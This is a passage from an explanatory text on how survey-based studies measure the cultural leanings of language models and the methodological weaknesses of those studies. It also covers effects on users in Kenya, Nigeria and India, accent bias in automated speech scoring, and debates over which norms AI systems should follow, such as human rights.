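Outsiders could read Meta's rule on "shaheed" and object to it because it was written down. Language models also favour some answers on questions that no written rule settles, such as whether divorce is justifiable or whether people should respect authority more. To find out whose opinions those answers resemble, researchers give the models questionnaires meant for people.

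Many of these studies draw on one of two sources. The World Values Survey asks representative samples of adults in dozens of countries about religion, family, politics and work, and it finished its latest complete round in 2022. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, covers similar topics in its Global Attitudes surveys. The usual method has four steps:

1. Choose multiple-choice questions for which the survey has published each country's answers.
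2. Put each question to the model many times and count its answers, or read off the probability it assigns to each option.
3. Compare this distribution with the distribution of answers in each country.
4. Average the results over all the questions and rank the countries by similarity.

### One minus the Jensen–Shannon distance

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, combined 2,556 questions from the two surveys into a dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, and proposed a measure of similarity that later studies have reused. For a single question it is

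$$S = 1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

*P* is the model's distribution of answers, *Q* is the country's, and *M* is their average. *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far one distribution is from another, and is the same measure used to keep the Boston driving policy close to its previous behavior. With logarithms to base 2, *S* ranges from 0 (no answers in common) to 1 (identical distributions).

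Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.7 and "no" with probability 0.3, while 40% of people in a country say yes and 60% say no. The distribution halfway between them is 0.55 yes and 0.45 no. The model's distance from it is 0.068 and the country's is 0.065, which average 0.067. The square root of that is 0.26, and subtracting it from 1 gives a similarity of about 0.74.

The measure gives a model a higher score for matching the spread of opinion as well as the majority view. If 70% of people in a country answer yes, a model that always answers yes scores 0.59, while a model that answers at random scores 0.83. Real models are often overconfident in this way. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model that Durmus and colleagues tested gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, although 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose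 it. Overconfidence lowers a model's similarity to almost every country, so the ranking of countries is more informative than the scores.

### Results from 2023 and 2024

Durmus and colleagues tested a model from their employer, Anthropic. Its answers most resembled those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and several European and South American countries. Most of its training text was in English, and most of the raters who supplied human feedback were North American. However, the amount of training on that feedback had no strong effect on whose opinions the answers resembled, which suggests that the raters were not the main cause.

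*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared answers from OpenAI's GPT with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay and furthest from those from Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. The more a nation's culture differed from that of the United States, the less its people's answers resembled GPT's, with a correlation of −0.70 across 49 nations. Similarity to GPT correlated more strongly with the United Nations' index of human development, at 0.85, so wealth and education may explain the pattern as well as Western culture does. On some of the dimensions underlying the answers, GPT was an outlier relative to all the nations, including those closest to it overall.

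GPT also resembled Western respondents in a task that did not ask for opinions. Given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", people can pair hair with beard, because they are the same kind of thing, or hair with shampoo, because shampoo is used on hair. People in societies that psychologists call WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic) are more likely than people elsewhere to pair by category. Across 20 such triads, GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

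Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, used ten survey questions that place 107 countries and territories on a map. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival (an emphasis on economic and physical security) to self-expression. All five GPT models they tested gave answers that fell near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The researchers also told the models to answer as an average person born and living in a given country. The table shows how far GPT-4o's answers were on the map from those of real people.

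| Country or territory | Distance with no country named | Distance with the country named |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Average of all | 2.42 | 1.57 |

Naming the country in the prompt moved GPT-4o's answers closer to local survey responses for 71% of the countries and territories, and GPT-4 Turbo's for 81%. GPT-4o's answers almost exactly matched Finland's when the prompt named no country, but matched less well when it asked the model to answer as a Finn. The original match was evidently a coincidence and not a sign that the model had an accurate picture of Finnish opinion.

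Changing the language of the question had less effect on the model's answers. When Durmus and colleagues asked their questions in Russian, the answers still resembled those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans more than those of Russians.

### Models from China, Europe and the United States

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) found that Chinese models mostly share the Western resemblance, which suggests that it does not come from the developer's home country. The study gave 63 survey questions in 11 languages to ten models from American, European and Chinese companies, and compared the answers with those from 11 countries. Whatever the models' origin, their answers leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Most answers were fairly neutral, but some were progressive, especially on social tolerance. Of the World Values Survey questions used in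 the study, people in different countries disagreed most about whether homosexuality is justifiable, yet the models rated it as highly justifiable in most settings.

Again, naming a country in the prompt worked better than writing the prompt in its language, and doing both was no better than naming the country in English. For individualism, the correlation between the countries' real scores and the models' scores averaged 0.36 when only the language changed and 0.78 when an English prompt named the country. For long-term orientation (roughly, a preference for planning and thrift), naming the country raised the correlation only from 0.14 to 0.38.

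Some Chinese models resemble Chinese respondents. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen was close to Chinese values on every dimension it measured. DeepSeek, another Chinese model, was closer to the American models in its low acceptance of unequal power. One explanation the paper offers is that DeepSeek's developers had international users in mind. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) cites a study in which answers from GPT-4, an American model, matched Chinese values better than American ones.

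*Cross-Cultural Value Alignment Frameworks for Responsible AI Governance* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) brings together the team's own tests of more than 20 Chinese and Western models. The Western models were persistently biased towards the United States, but neither group represented other cultures reliably. Both groups also under-represented younger people, which a comparison of national averages would miss.

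Chinese models may also differ from Western ones because of political controls. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) asked DeepSeek and four American models how acceptable they found the conduct in various scenarios. DeepSeek differed most from the others when the scenario was in Mandarin and involved institutions, and less when either the language or the subject changed. The paper attributes this to moderation of politically sensitive topics such as corruption. If so, the answers reflect a deliberate choice rather than a pattern learned from Chinese text. But DeepSeek was the only Chinese model tested, so the result may not apply to other Chinese models.

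Changing the language of a prompt can change a model's answers without bringing them closer to local opinion. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that the position a model treats as politically neutral shifts with the prompt's language, but not in a consistent direction. Two languages could be far apart on one topic and switch positions on another. When the researchers grouped languages by these shifts, the groups matched the political scientist Samuel Huntington's division of the world into civilisations barely better than chance. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) likewise found that a multilingual model's civic and moral judgments varied with the language but did not preserve the moral differences between countries.

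This is partly because people in many countries speak the same language. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tests GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models, and compares their English answers with survey results from Great Britain, Kenya and the United States. No single set of English answers could match all three countries' results.

A country can also look well represented by accident. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models described different countries' values in nearly the same way, placing them close to the middle of almost every scale. Such a model will score well on a country whose real values are near the middle, even if it has learned nothing specific about that country.

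### Models built for India

Several countries have responded by building models of their own. Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Foreign*, tested whether six models built for Indian users reflect Indian values better than six global models do. They chose 94 questions from GlobalOpinionQA on which Indians and Americans disagree, and calculated which country each model was closer to:

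$$\text{nCAD} = \frac{S(\text{model, India}) - S(\text{model, US})}{1 - S(\text{India, US})}$$

*S* is the similarity measure above, and the denominator is the largest possible lean on that question. A result of 1 means the model matches India, and −1 means it matches the United States. If a model's similarity is 0.50 to India and 0.60 to the United States, and the similarity between the two countries is 0.55, the result is −0.10/0.45, or about −0.22.

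Sarvam-M, which had been one of the better Indian models in the other tests, has the same average. It comes from the same company whose tokenizer handles Indian languages so efficiently. No Indian model leaned significantly towards India. Before the researchers applied the denominator, three leaned significantly towards the United States and the other three were near zero. A score near zero can mean either that a model is halfway between the two countries or that it is equally unlike both.

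One question was whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. In India, 30% of respondents said "very good" and 17% "very bad", compared with 4% and 63% in the United States. Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98%.

Sarvam-M, a fine-tuned version of a model from the French company Mistral, leaned further towards the United States than the original did. It answered 79% of questions about Indian customs correctly, against 81% for the original. Prompting the models in Hindi, or telling them to answer as an average Indian, made little difference to their opinions. Agarwal and colleagues blame a shortage of text grounded in Indian culture, especially in the first and largest round of training. By their account, fine-tuning improves a model's Hindi without changing most of its opinions.

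These results don't show that the Indian models' answers are specifically American. The researchers compared them with only two countries, on questions chosen because those countries disagree. If most of the world rejects military rule, a model that answers against it will look American in this test, though its answer may reflect a widely held view.

### Forced choices between countries

Other studies use no surveys and instead make a model choose between places. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave ten models 100 such choices in the summer of 2024. One prompt describes two job candidates, one from India and one from the United Kingdom, and asks for a one-word answer on whom to interview. GPT-3.5 made a choice in 95 of the 100 cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25. Because the score counts every choice as bias, a model that picked India half the time and the United Kingdom the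 other half would get the worst possible result. The score therefore measures how often a model chooses without grounds, not which region it favours.

A much larger audit, *The silicon gaze* by Kerche, Zook and Graham, put 20.3 million queries about countries, states, cities and neighbourhoods to ChatGPT. The queries made the model choose between two places on questions such as which country has the fastest-growing technology sector or where people are more beautiful, according to *When Models Map the World* (2026), an online essay. Digital Watch's *Why AI systems privilege Western perspectives* reports that the answers did show a direction, with Western Europe, the United States and parts of East Asia doing best and low-income countries, particularly in Africa, coming last. The University of Oxford (2026), where two of the three researchers work, says the biases they identify help explain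 why richer, well-documented places keep ranking well.

Kerche and colleagues argue that such bias is intrinsic to generative AI and not a correctable anomaly. That may be true of the associations in the training text. But no data could show where people are more beautiful, so a model should decline to answer that question. The gap between 95 choices and 25 suggests that developers can influence how often a model declines.

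A language model's apparent preferences between countries can depend on whether it is allowed to give a neutral answer. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries, and reported that it valued American lives below Chinese lives and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison for 11 countries with two rating scales. GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale that included that option.

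Which version is more realistic depends on the use. A person who asks a chatbot whose lives matter more can get a neutral answer, so the five-point scale better reflects what that person will see. A program that has to rank job applicants from 11 countries has no neutral option, and a slight preference could decide who gets an interview. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) similarly finds that a model's preferences, including those between countries, change with the setting in which a company deploys it.

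### How much depends on the question format

The neutral option is one example of a broader objection. Khan and colleagues argue that many survey results reflect the design of the test more than any stable property of the model. They gave five leading models 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and changed only the presentation. They reversed the order of options that ran from "very important" to "not at all important", and they asked for the text of the answer in some versions and only its number in others. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the comparison.

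Shifts of that size can change which country a model resembles. Suppose the average answer to a question is 0.65 in country A and 0.40 in country B. A model that answers 0.60 with the options in one order and 0.45 with the order reversed is closer to A in the first case and to B in the second.

Khan and colleagues also tested whether a few topics can represent a whole culture. They grouped countries using six standard dimensions of culture, then tried to recover the groups using fewer. With only one or two dimensions, the result was close to chance for both real survey data and models. This is a reason for caution about studies such as Tao and colleagues', which describe a culture with ten questions and two axes.

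Researchers can address part of the objection by averaging. In the example above, the model's average over both orders is 0.525, halfway between the two countries, so the apparent resemblance disappears. Agarwal and colleagues averaged over up to 24 orders of each question's options and still found that Sarvam-M leaned towards the United States. Tao and colleagues averaged over ten wordings of their prompt for all but the oldest model. In their results, GPT-4o was 0.45 from the Netherlands and 4.10 from Jordan, a gap that is unlikely to come from wording alone. Its distances from Finland and Andorra (0.20 and 0.21) are too close to rank.

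Averaging over orders does not fix every kind of instability. Researchers still have to decide whether a scale should have a neutral point, or whether a model should explain itself before answering, which also changed the preferences in Khan and colleagues' experiments. Agreement between studies provides only limited reassurance, because so many use the same two surveys.

The evidence against prompting by country is weaker than it looks. Khan and colleagues told models to answer as people from particular countries and measured the distance between the models' answers and the real ones. This distance was 6.14 times the typical distance between two countries with a standard prompt, and 1.94 times with a prompt tuned on half of the real answers. But GlobalOpinionQA records each country's results as shares of respondents, so a country's position has to be an average, while a model asked for one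 answer gives one answer. If half the people in every country answer 0 and half answer 1, all the countries have the same average, 0.5, but a model that imitated one citizen perfectly would be 0.5 away from it.

The researchers also did not measure how much people's answers change when the format changes in the same ways. They compared the models' shifts with differences between countries. This shows that the shifts matter for ranking countries, but it does not show that models are less consistent than people. The researchers caution that their results do not make such evaluations "fundamentally invalid".

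### From survey answers to conversation

People rarely ask a chatbot to rate the importance of leisure from 1 to 4. People's answers to the World Values Survey correlate with their behavior, but Tao and colleagues warn that language models' answers may not. *Calibrated to Whom?* cites evidence that models' multiple-choice answers can differ from their open-ended ones.

Establishing which option a model chooses is harder than it seems. Durmus et al. and Agarwal et al. used the probabilities that models assign to the options. *LLMs and Cultural Values* scored the written replies instead, because earlier research had found that for some models the most probable first token differs from the written answer more than half the time. But written replies can be inconsistent. When asked how important leisure was in its life, GPT-4 sometimes answered "very important" and sometimes "not at all important",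 with the explanation that an AI needs no leisure. Averaging these replies would suggest a moderate opinion that neither expressed.

Tests with open questions provide some support for the surveys, since the models that answered tax and emergency questions with American rules did so in ordinary prose. But those tests concerned facts and institutions, and a model can apply American tax law by default without expressing American views on divorce.

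Telling a model the user's nationality can also produce differences between countries that surveys don't show. Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. By default, it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. When the prompt asked how someone from Russia would answer, that rose to 73.9%, and its explanation was that Russians hold traditional family values. In the survey, about 31% of Russians and about 31% of Americans gave that answer.

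Stereotypes also appear in the wording of models' answers. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Meta's Llama sometimes began with "Comrade" when answering as a Russian. Google's Gemini, asked to imagine an ideal job as a Dutch person, described leading bicycle tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories. Multiple-choice scores would miss this, and a user who gave a nationality to get more relevant advice might get stereotypes instead.

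### Whether a model should match a national average

Some questions about values have correct answers. If a student asks what most Jordanians think about divorce, a survey can show whether a model's reply is right, and a model that gets it wrong has a performance gap. Country prompts test whether a model can report such views accurately. If the student instead asks whether divorce is wrong, a model that disagrees with the Jordanians who would say yes has not made a factual error, and it has a target mismatch only if it ought to agree with them.

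A developer who wants a model to reflect national opinion has to decide what that means. In a country where 60% of people accept divorce and 40% reject it, a model could give each answer in proportion, so that two users with the same question might get opposite advice. It could always side with the majority, so that the other 40% never hear their own view. Or it could report that opinion is divided and decline to take a side. The first model would score perfectly on the Jensen–Shannon measure and the second would score worse, though many users would find the first one useless.

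Some majority views also conflict with other standards that developers may want to uphold. In *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia therefore checked how closely five models' answers matched those from WEIRD countries and whether they conflicted with human rights principles.

To match Indian opinion on military rule, Sarvam-M would have to call it "very good" nearly a third of the time. Agarwal and colleagues argue that neutrality may suit a global model but is a failure in one built for a particular community. Durmus and colleagues make no claim about the ideal level of representation.

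## What users in different countries report and do

Questionnaires show that a model's answers resemble Finnish opinion more than Jordanian opinion, but they don't show whether using the model leaves anyone in Jordan worse off. To study effects on users, researchers have surveyed them about their problems, interviewed professionals and compared people's work with and without AI.

### Extra work in Kenya and Nigeria

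For *Alignment Debt*, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) surveyed 411 chatbot users, 282 in Kenya and 129 in Nigeria. They use "alignment debt" to mean the extra work people do when a system does not fit their language, surroundings or needs. Respondents ticked the "challenges and/or concerns" they had with AI tools, and the researchers sorted the options into four categories. The table shows how common each category was among the 385 people whose answers they could classify.

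| Category | Complaints counted | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural and linguistic | Misunderstands my accent or language, lacks cultural awareness, is biased, feels judgmental or rude | 51.9% |
| Infrastructural | Needs a stronger internet signal, takes too long to load | 43.1% |
| Epistemic (about knowledge) | Gives wrong answers, shares misinformation, does not show sources or reasoning | 33.8% |
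| Interaction | I struggle with prompting or being understood | 14.0% |

About a third of these users had complaints in more than one category. Infrastructural problems were more common in Kenya (47.0%) than in Nigeria (33.9%), as were interaction problems (17.4% against 6.1%).

Oyemike and colleagues report that everyone they scored had at least one kind of alignment debt, which is because they scored only people who had ticked at least one complaint in the table. They left out the 26 people who had ticked only a privacy concern or only "Other". The question also asked about concerns, so someone who worries about misinformation counts even if they have never noticed any.

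Most respondents (84.6%) said they checked the AI's answers against another source. The most common was Google (64.5%), followed by academic or other authoritative databases (24.1%) and Wikipedia (13.9%). People with epistemic complaints were more likely to check than people without them (91.5% against 80.8%). People with connection problems checked slightly less often than others. That difference could be due to chance, though a poor connection could also make it harder to check answers online.

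Looking something up does not help users whose accents the system misunderstands. They rephrase their requests, avoid certain dialects or adopt a more "standard" way of speaking. Users with poor connections wait or retry, and give up when the mobile data costs more than the answer is worth. The survey did not measure how much time or money this took.

The study also had no comparison group in a richer country. People everywhere complain about wrong answers and missing sources, so the figure for epistemic complaints may have little to do with regional assumptions. About 29% of respondents complained about accents, and other research gives that complaint more support. *Investigating Accent Bias in AI Intelligibility of L2 English Accents* (2026) found that the accuracy of Siri and Google Assistant varied with the speaker's first language, while human experts' accuracy did not. *AfriVox* (2026),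 a benchmark for speech models, found large differences in performance even among African languages that the models officially support. Fine-tuning one model for three Nigerian languages cut its transcription errors by up to 54%, so local data can narrow the gap.

About 95% of the respondents were under 35, 85% had a university-level or other tertiary education, and 79% used AI every day. Oyemike and colleagues argue that other Kenyans and Nigerians would have more trouble. That is likely for problems with connectivity and English, but less clear for other problems, because heavy users have more opportunities to encounter them. People who had tried a chatbot and abandoned it were unlikely to answer the survey.

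### Writing suggestions for Indian and American writers

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, observed what people did instead of asking them. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant wrote four short texts in English, three about their favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and one asking their boss for two weeks' leave. A randomly chosen group from each country received suggestions from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's latest model. Up to ten words of grey text appeared after what they had typed, and they could press tab to accept it.

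| | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per text without AI | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Average time per text with AI | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Time saved | 35% | 30% |
| Suggestions accepted | 25% | 19% |
| Share of the text that came from AI | 53% | 42% |

Although the difference in time saved was not statistically significant, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Americans benefited more, because they wrote faster relative to the number of suggestions they accepted. But this measure divides a person's total writing speed, including words typed by hand, by the number of suggestions accepted. Two people who both write 24 words a minute would therefore score 6 and 4 if the first accepted four suggestions and the second accepted six. The Indian participants also wrote more slowly without AI, which would lower their score even if each suggestion saved them as much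 time as it saved the Americans.

The researchers also found that Indians altered suggestions in 63.5% of texts and Americans in 59.4%, and took this as a sign that the suggestions suited Indians less well. But a gap of four points could easily arise by chance with 144 Indian and 116 American texts. The researchers made the gap look much more certain by running their test on 100 random resamplings of the same texts, which add no new information.

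The evidence for a change in style is stronger. The researchers trained a classifier to identify whether a text's author was Indian or American. It was right 90.6% of the time for texts written without AI and 83.5% for texts written with it. For the leave requests alone, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time, since 36 of the 65 people who received suggestions were Indian. Participants were not asked about food or festivals in the leave requests, so the loss of Indian subject matter is unlikely to explain the whole change.

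AI suggestions also made texts within each country more alike, by a similar amount in both. To test whether one group had moved towards the other, the researchers compared texts by Indians who had suggestions with texts by Americans who did not, and vice versa. Similarity rose in both comparisons, but the effect was nearly twice as large when the Indians had the suggestions. Both effects were small, and the significance tests overstate how certain the results are because each text appears in more than 20 pairs.

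The first food GPT-4o suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. The suggestions adapted once a participant had typed enough to show an Indian context. GPT-4o could therefore suggest Indian festivals but did not do so without that context, just as models that can give Spain's emergency number may still answer 911.

Most participants ignored these first suggestions. Among Indians, five of the 36 who wrote with AI (13.9%) chose Christmas, as did three of the 24 who wrote without it (12.5%). AI had a subtler effect on how participants described holidays. One participant without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali and lighting earthen lamps. Another, with AI, also mentioned lamps but filled out the text with "family gatherings and joyous celebrations", a phrase that would suit almost any holiday.

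Whether the change in style harms a writer depends on what the writer wants. An Indian applying to an American company may be glad to sound American, while someone writing to an Indian manager may come across as too informal. The experiment's closing survey covered participants' backgrounds and values, but not whether they liked what they had written. They had little reason to care, since each received $2 for four texts of at least 50 words. People writing to their real boss would probably edit more carefully. But Indians on an international website may know American culture unusually well, so the shift could be larger for other Indians.

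### Accents in automated scoring

A chatbot user whose accent causes errors can rephrase the question, but a job applicant may never learn that their accent lowered their score. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports on a University of Washington study of AI scoring in interviews and tests. Models from Google and OpenAI gave American and British speakers higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers, even when everyone read the same script.

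In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested six models that judge speech and found that they consistently rewarded louder audio. The models' written explanations rarely mentioned the feature of the sound that changed the judgment. An employer who reads the explanation for a low score is therefore unlikely to learn that volume or an accent was the reason.

Some models judge speech poorly whatever the speaker's accent. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) cites tests of Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba. Without fine-tuning, its fluency scores had almost no correlation with human ratings (0.053), while a fine-tuned version had a correlation of up to 0.85. But if the raters treat British or American pronunciation as correct, the fine-tuned model will mark down Nigerians who have spoken English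 all their lives. That would be the wrong standard for a test of whether people can make themselves understood in Lagos.

Studies of other tasks have found weaker or different effects. *VIBE* (2026) measured how much models' responses changed with the speaker's accent. In a check with 24 speakers, the average was 8.25 when the models gave advice and 1.97 when they reviewed candidates. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared the quality of models' replies to people with different accents, and in its overall ranking no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English. One model's replies to speakers with a southern British accent scored 0.59 points higher for helpfulness than those to speakers with an Eastern European accent. For the model with the best replies overall, the largest gap between accents was 0.14. Accent bias therefore seems to depend heavily on the model and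 the task, and an employer would have to test the system it plans to use.

Allison Koenecke, who studies speech technology at Cornell Tech, says in Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) that many of the 100 largest US companies use HireVue, which transcribes and scores applicants' recorded answers. HireVue says that it evaluates candidates only on job-related grounds. However, transcription errors can make a good answer look confused, so a tool that scores transcripts can disadvantage applicants with some accents even if it doesn't judge accents directly.

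A human interviewer would not necessarily be fairer than the software. *To hire or not to hire* found that people making hiring decisions also favoured standard accents, because they judged those speakers more competent. Even evaluators who were not native speakers did so. But interviewers differ, so an applicant whom one underrates may do better at the next company. If many employers use the same model, the applicant may meet the same bias at each of them.

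### Ambitious uses where help is scarce

*Building LLMs?* (Popken and Raman, 2026) gives a more favourable picture of AI outside the West. For a University of California, Berkeley, project, Popken and Raman interviewed 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries about language models in law, education and journalism. Those in the Global South (broadly, Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and much of Asia) tended to use the models for more complex and valuable tasks. They were also generally positive about the effects on their communities, while many in Europe, North America and Oceania were more cautious.

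Popken and Raman explain this partly by a shortage of alternatives, since language models have begun to stand in for lawyers, teachers and journalists where institutions are overstretched. In Singapore's small claims tribunals, where lawyers do not take part, a chatbot gives people free legal information. In the United Arab Emirates, an AI tutor translates lessons between English and Arabic for students who struggle with the language of instruction. Mistakes are also more serious in these uses. A lawyer who uses a model to tidy a letter can correct an error before sending it, but a claimant who relies on a model to explain how to file a case may not know enough to notice an error, and can lose the case because of it.

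Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are rich countries, so poverty alone cannot explain these examples. Some of the other examples are modest, such as journalists in South Africa and India using language models for routine sports reports, which leaves them more time for original stories. The interviews covered fewer than three people per country on average, across three professions, so they can show why someone uses AI in a certain way but not how common that use is. The interviewees were also professionals, and the claimants and students who depend on these tools might judge them differently.

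### Comparison with no service

An imperfect tool can still be better than what people would otherwise have. Suppose that people in one town are each owed $1,000. Without help, half file a claim correctly and recover the money, and the rest give up, so the average gain is $500. With a chatbot, 70% file correctly and 30% file wrongly and pay a $100 fee, so the average is 0.7 × 1,000 − 0.3 × 100 = $670. In another town, a free advice centre helps 90% to file correctly, and the other 10% pay the fee, so the average is $890. The chatbot raises the average in the first town but would lower it in the second if it replaced the centre.

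If filing wrongly cost more than about $667, people in the first town would do better without the chatbot. An error could easily cost that much in an eviction dispute, where someone might lose their home because of bad advice. People given confident but wrong advice may also be less careful than people with no advice.

This argument supports using the chatbot in the first town, but it does not justify a regional fault. If 85% of people in the chatbot's home country filed correctly with its help, but only 70% did abroad because it sometimes applied the home country's rules, that fault would cost each foreign claimant an average of $165, though they would still be better off than with no help.

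Most respondents to the survey in Kenya and Nigeria used AI daily and 27% paid for a subscription, which is some evidence that the benefits outweigh the trouble. But respondents could judge only the errors they noticed, and the survey probably missed people who found the tools useless. Some people would also receive service without AI. Patients in the Kenyan clinics saw a trained clinician with or without it, and the tool's effect on their recovery was unclear.

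Some people don't have access to the tool either. Popken and Raman report that some Mexican schools have only one computer, so an AI tutor could widen the gap between their pupils and those at better-equipped schools. Introducing a tool can also change the alternative to it. If a government hires fewer teachers because it has bought an AI tutor, a later comparison with "no teacher" will make the tutor look good, even though the tutor is partly why there is no teacher.

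## Arguments over whose norms an AI system should follow

Automated speaking tests can mark Nigerians down for not sounding British, and more recordings can't settle whether the tests should do so. Somebody has to choose the alignment target, meaning the values, preferences or rules that developers try to make a system follow. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how to choose it for a system used in many countries.

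Their proposals are easiest to compare when applied to the same request. Suppose a 24-year-old woman tells a chatbot that her parents have chosen a man for her to marry. She has met him once, has no strong feelings either way, and wants to know how to respond. She does not mention where she lives.

### Facts, laws, conventions and contested values

A good reply depends on four kinds of thing that vary from place to place.

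| What varies | Example | How to settle it | In the woman's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Emergency numbers, the drugs a clinic stocks | Check | Which helplines and legal advice services she can reach |
| Law | Whether a driver may overtake on a cycle street | Read statutes and court rulings | The minimum age for marriage, the penalty for forcing someone to marry |
| Convention | How drivers take turns at a merge | Watch what people there do | Whether to answer her parents directly or through an aunt |
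| Contested values | Whether bare arms in a video are immodest | No agreed method | How much weight her parents' wishes deserve |

People can easily agree on facts that differ by country, because the answer for one country does not contradict the answer for another. An American and a Spaniard can both accept that the emergency number is 911 in the United States and 112 in Spain. What a law requires is also largely a matter of fact, but whether an AI system should help enforce it may not be. People can agree that India prohibits maps with unofficial borders and still disagree about whether a map company should comply.

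Deciding whose conventions to follow is nearly as easy. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) defines a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people repeat because of the weight of precedent. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and collide if they choose differently. Neither has much reason to prefer one side as long as their choices match, so a foreign car loses nothing by keeping to the side that local drivers use.

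Contested values are harder because people who know the same facts still want different outcomes. A woman's parents may think a daughter should defer to her family, and her friends may think she should decide alone. Following local practice does not resolve this, because the parents and the friends live in the same town.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. It is merely reasonable if the evidence is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree. Without the phrase "across various backgrounds", a local value would count as a correct answer if nearly everyone in one country agreed with it.

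Leibo and colleagues, drawing on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, argue that people feel violations of rules peculiar to their own culture as strongly as violations of rules that most cultures share, and do not easily notice the difference. A developer may therefore mistake a contested value, such as "adults choose their own spouses", for common sense. A developer may also make the opposite mistake and treat answering through an aunt as a mere convention, when the woman's family would take a direct refusal as an insult.

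### A universal standard based on human rights

In *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022), Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues argue that most research on fairness in AI comes from Western institutions but shapes products people use everywhere, so Western values spread without open debate. They propose stating the values explicitly and basing them on human rights, with the United Nations' 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights as their main example.

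Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, considers human rights as one of three possible bases for AI principles. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, also co-wrote the 2022 paper, so the two are not independent. The argument has four steps:

1. People hold different moral views that are all reasonable, and evidence and reasoning will not bring everyone to the same one.
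2. Even a developer who had found the true moral theory would therefore be imposing it on people who disagreed.
3. Developers should instead look for principles that people can accept for different reasons. The philosopher John Rawls called this an overlapping consensus.
4. Human rights are a promising candidate. Some people support them because they consider human life sacred, others because they see a contract between state and citizen, and others because rights have a record of protecting people from harm.

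Article 16 of the declaration rules out forced marriage by requiring the "free and full consent" of both spouses. A chatbot that followed this principle would tell the woman that she may refuse, and it would not help her parents to threaten or deceive her. But she can also freely consent to a husband her parents have found, so the principle allows arranged marriage and gives her little help with the question she asked.

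Prabhakaran and colleagues regard respect for human rights as necessary for ethical AI but not sufficient, because rights protect only a set of especially important claims. Gabriel writes that rights not to be harmed have wide support but leave many decisions open, while rights to goods and services would guide developers more fully but have much less support around the world.

Critics object that human rights are Western values presented as universal, or even a form of neo-imperialism. Prabhakaran and colleagues reply that the committee that drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights included representatives from China, Chile, the Soviet Union, Lebanon and India. Two more agreements came in 1966, and a larger group of countries contributed to them after decolonisation. People have also used human rights to oppose authoritarian governments and to resist foreign intervention. The researchers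 concede that Western states have sometimes invoked human rights for strategic reasons.

This history is good evidence that people outside the West value human rights, but not that they interpret each right in the same way. Gabriel points to the same problem in ethical codes for AI. A review of 84 documents found that they converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but differed substantially on what the principles meant and how to apply them. Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were also under-represented among those who wrote the codes.

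"Free consent" has the same difficulty. If the woman accepts the match because a refusal would humiliate her parents, some people will see a free choice by a loving daughter and others will see coercion. Both groups can endorse Article 16. Rights can also conflict. A matchmaking site that lets users exclude people of certain castes respects the users' freedom to choose a spouse but also helps them discriminate.

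### Norms that fit the setting

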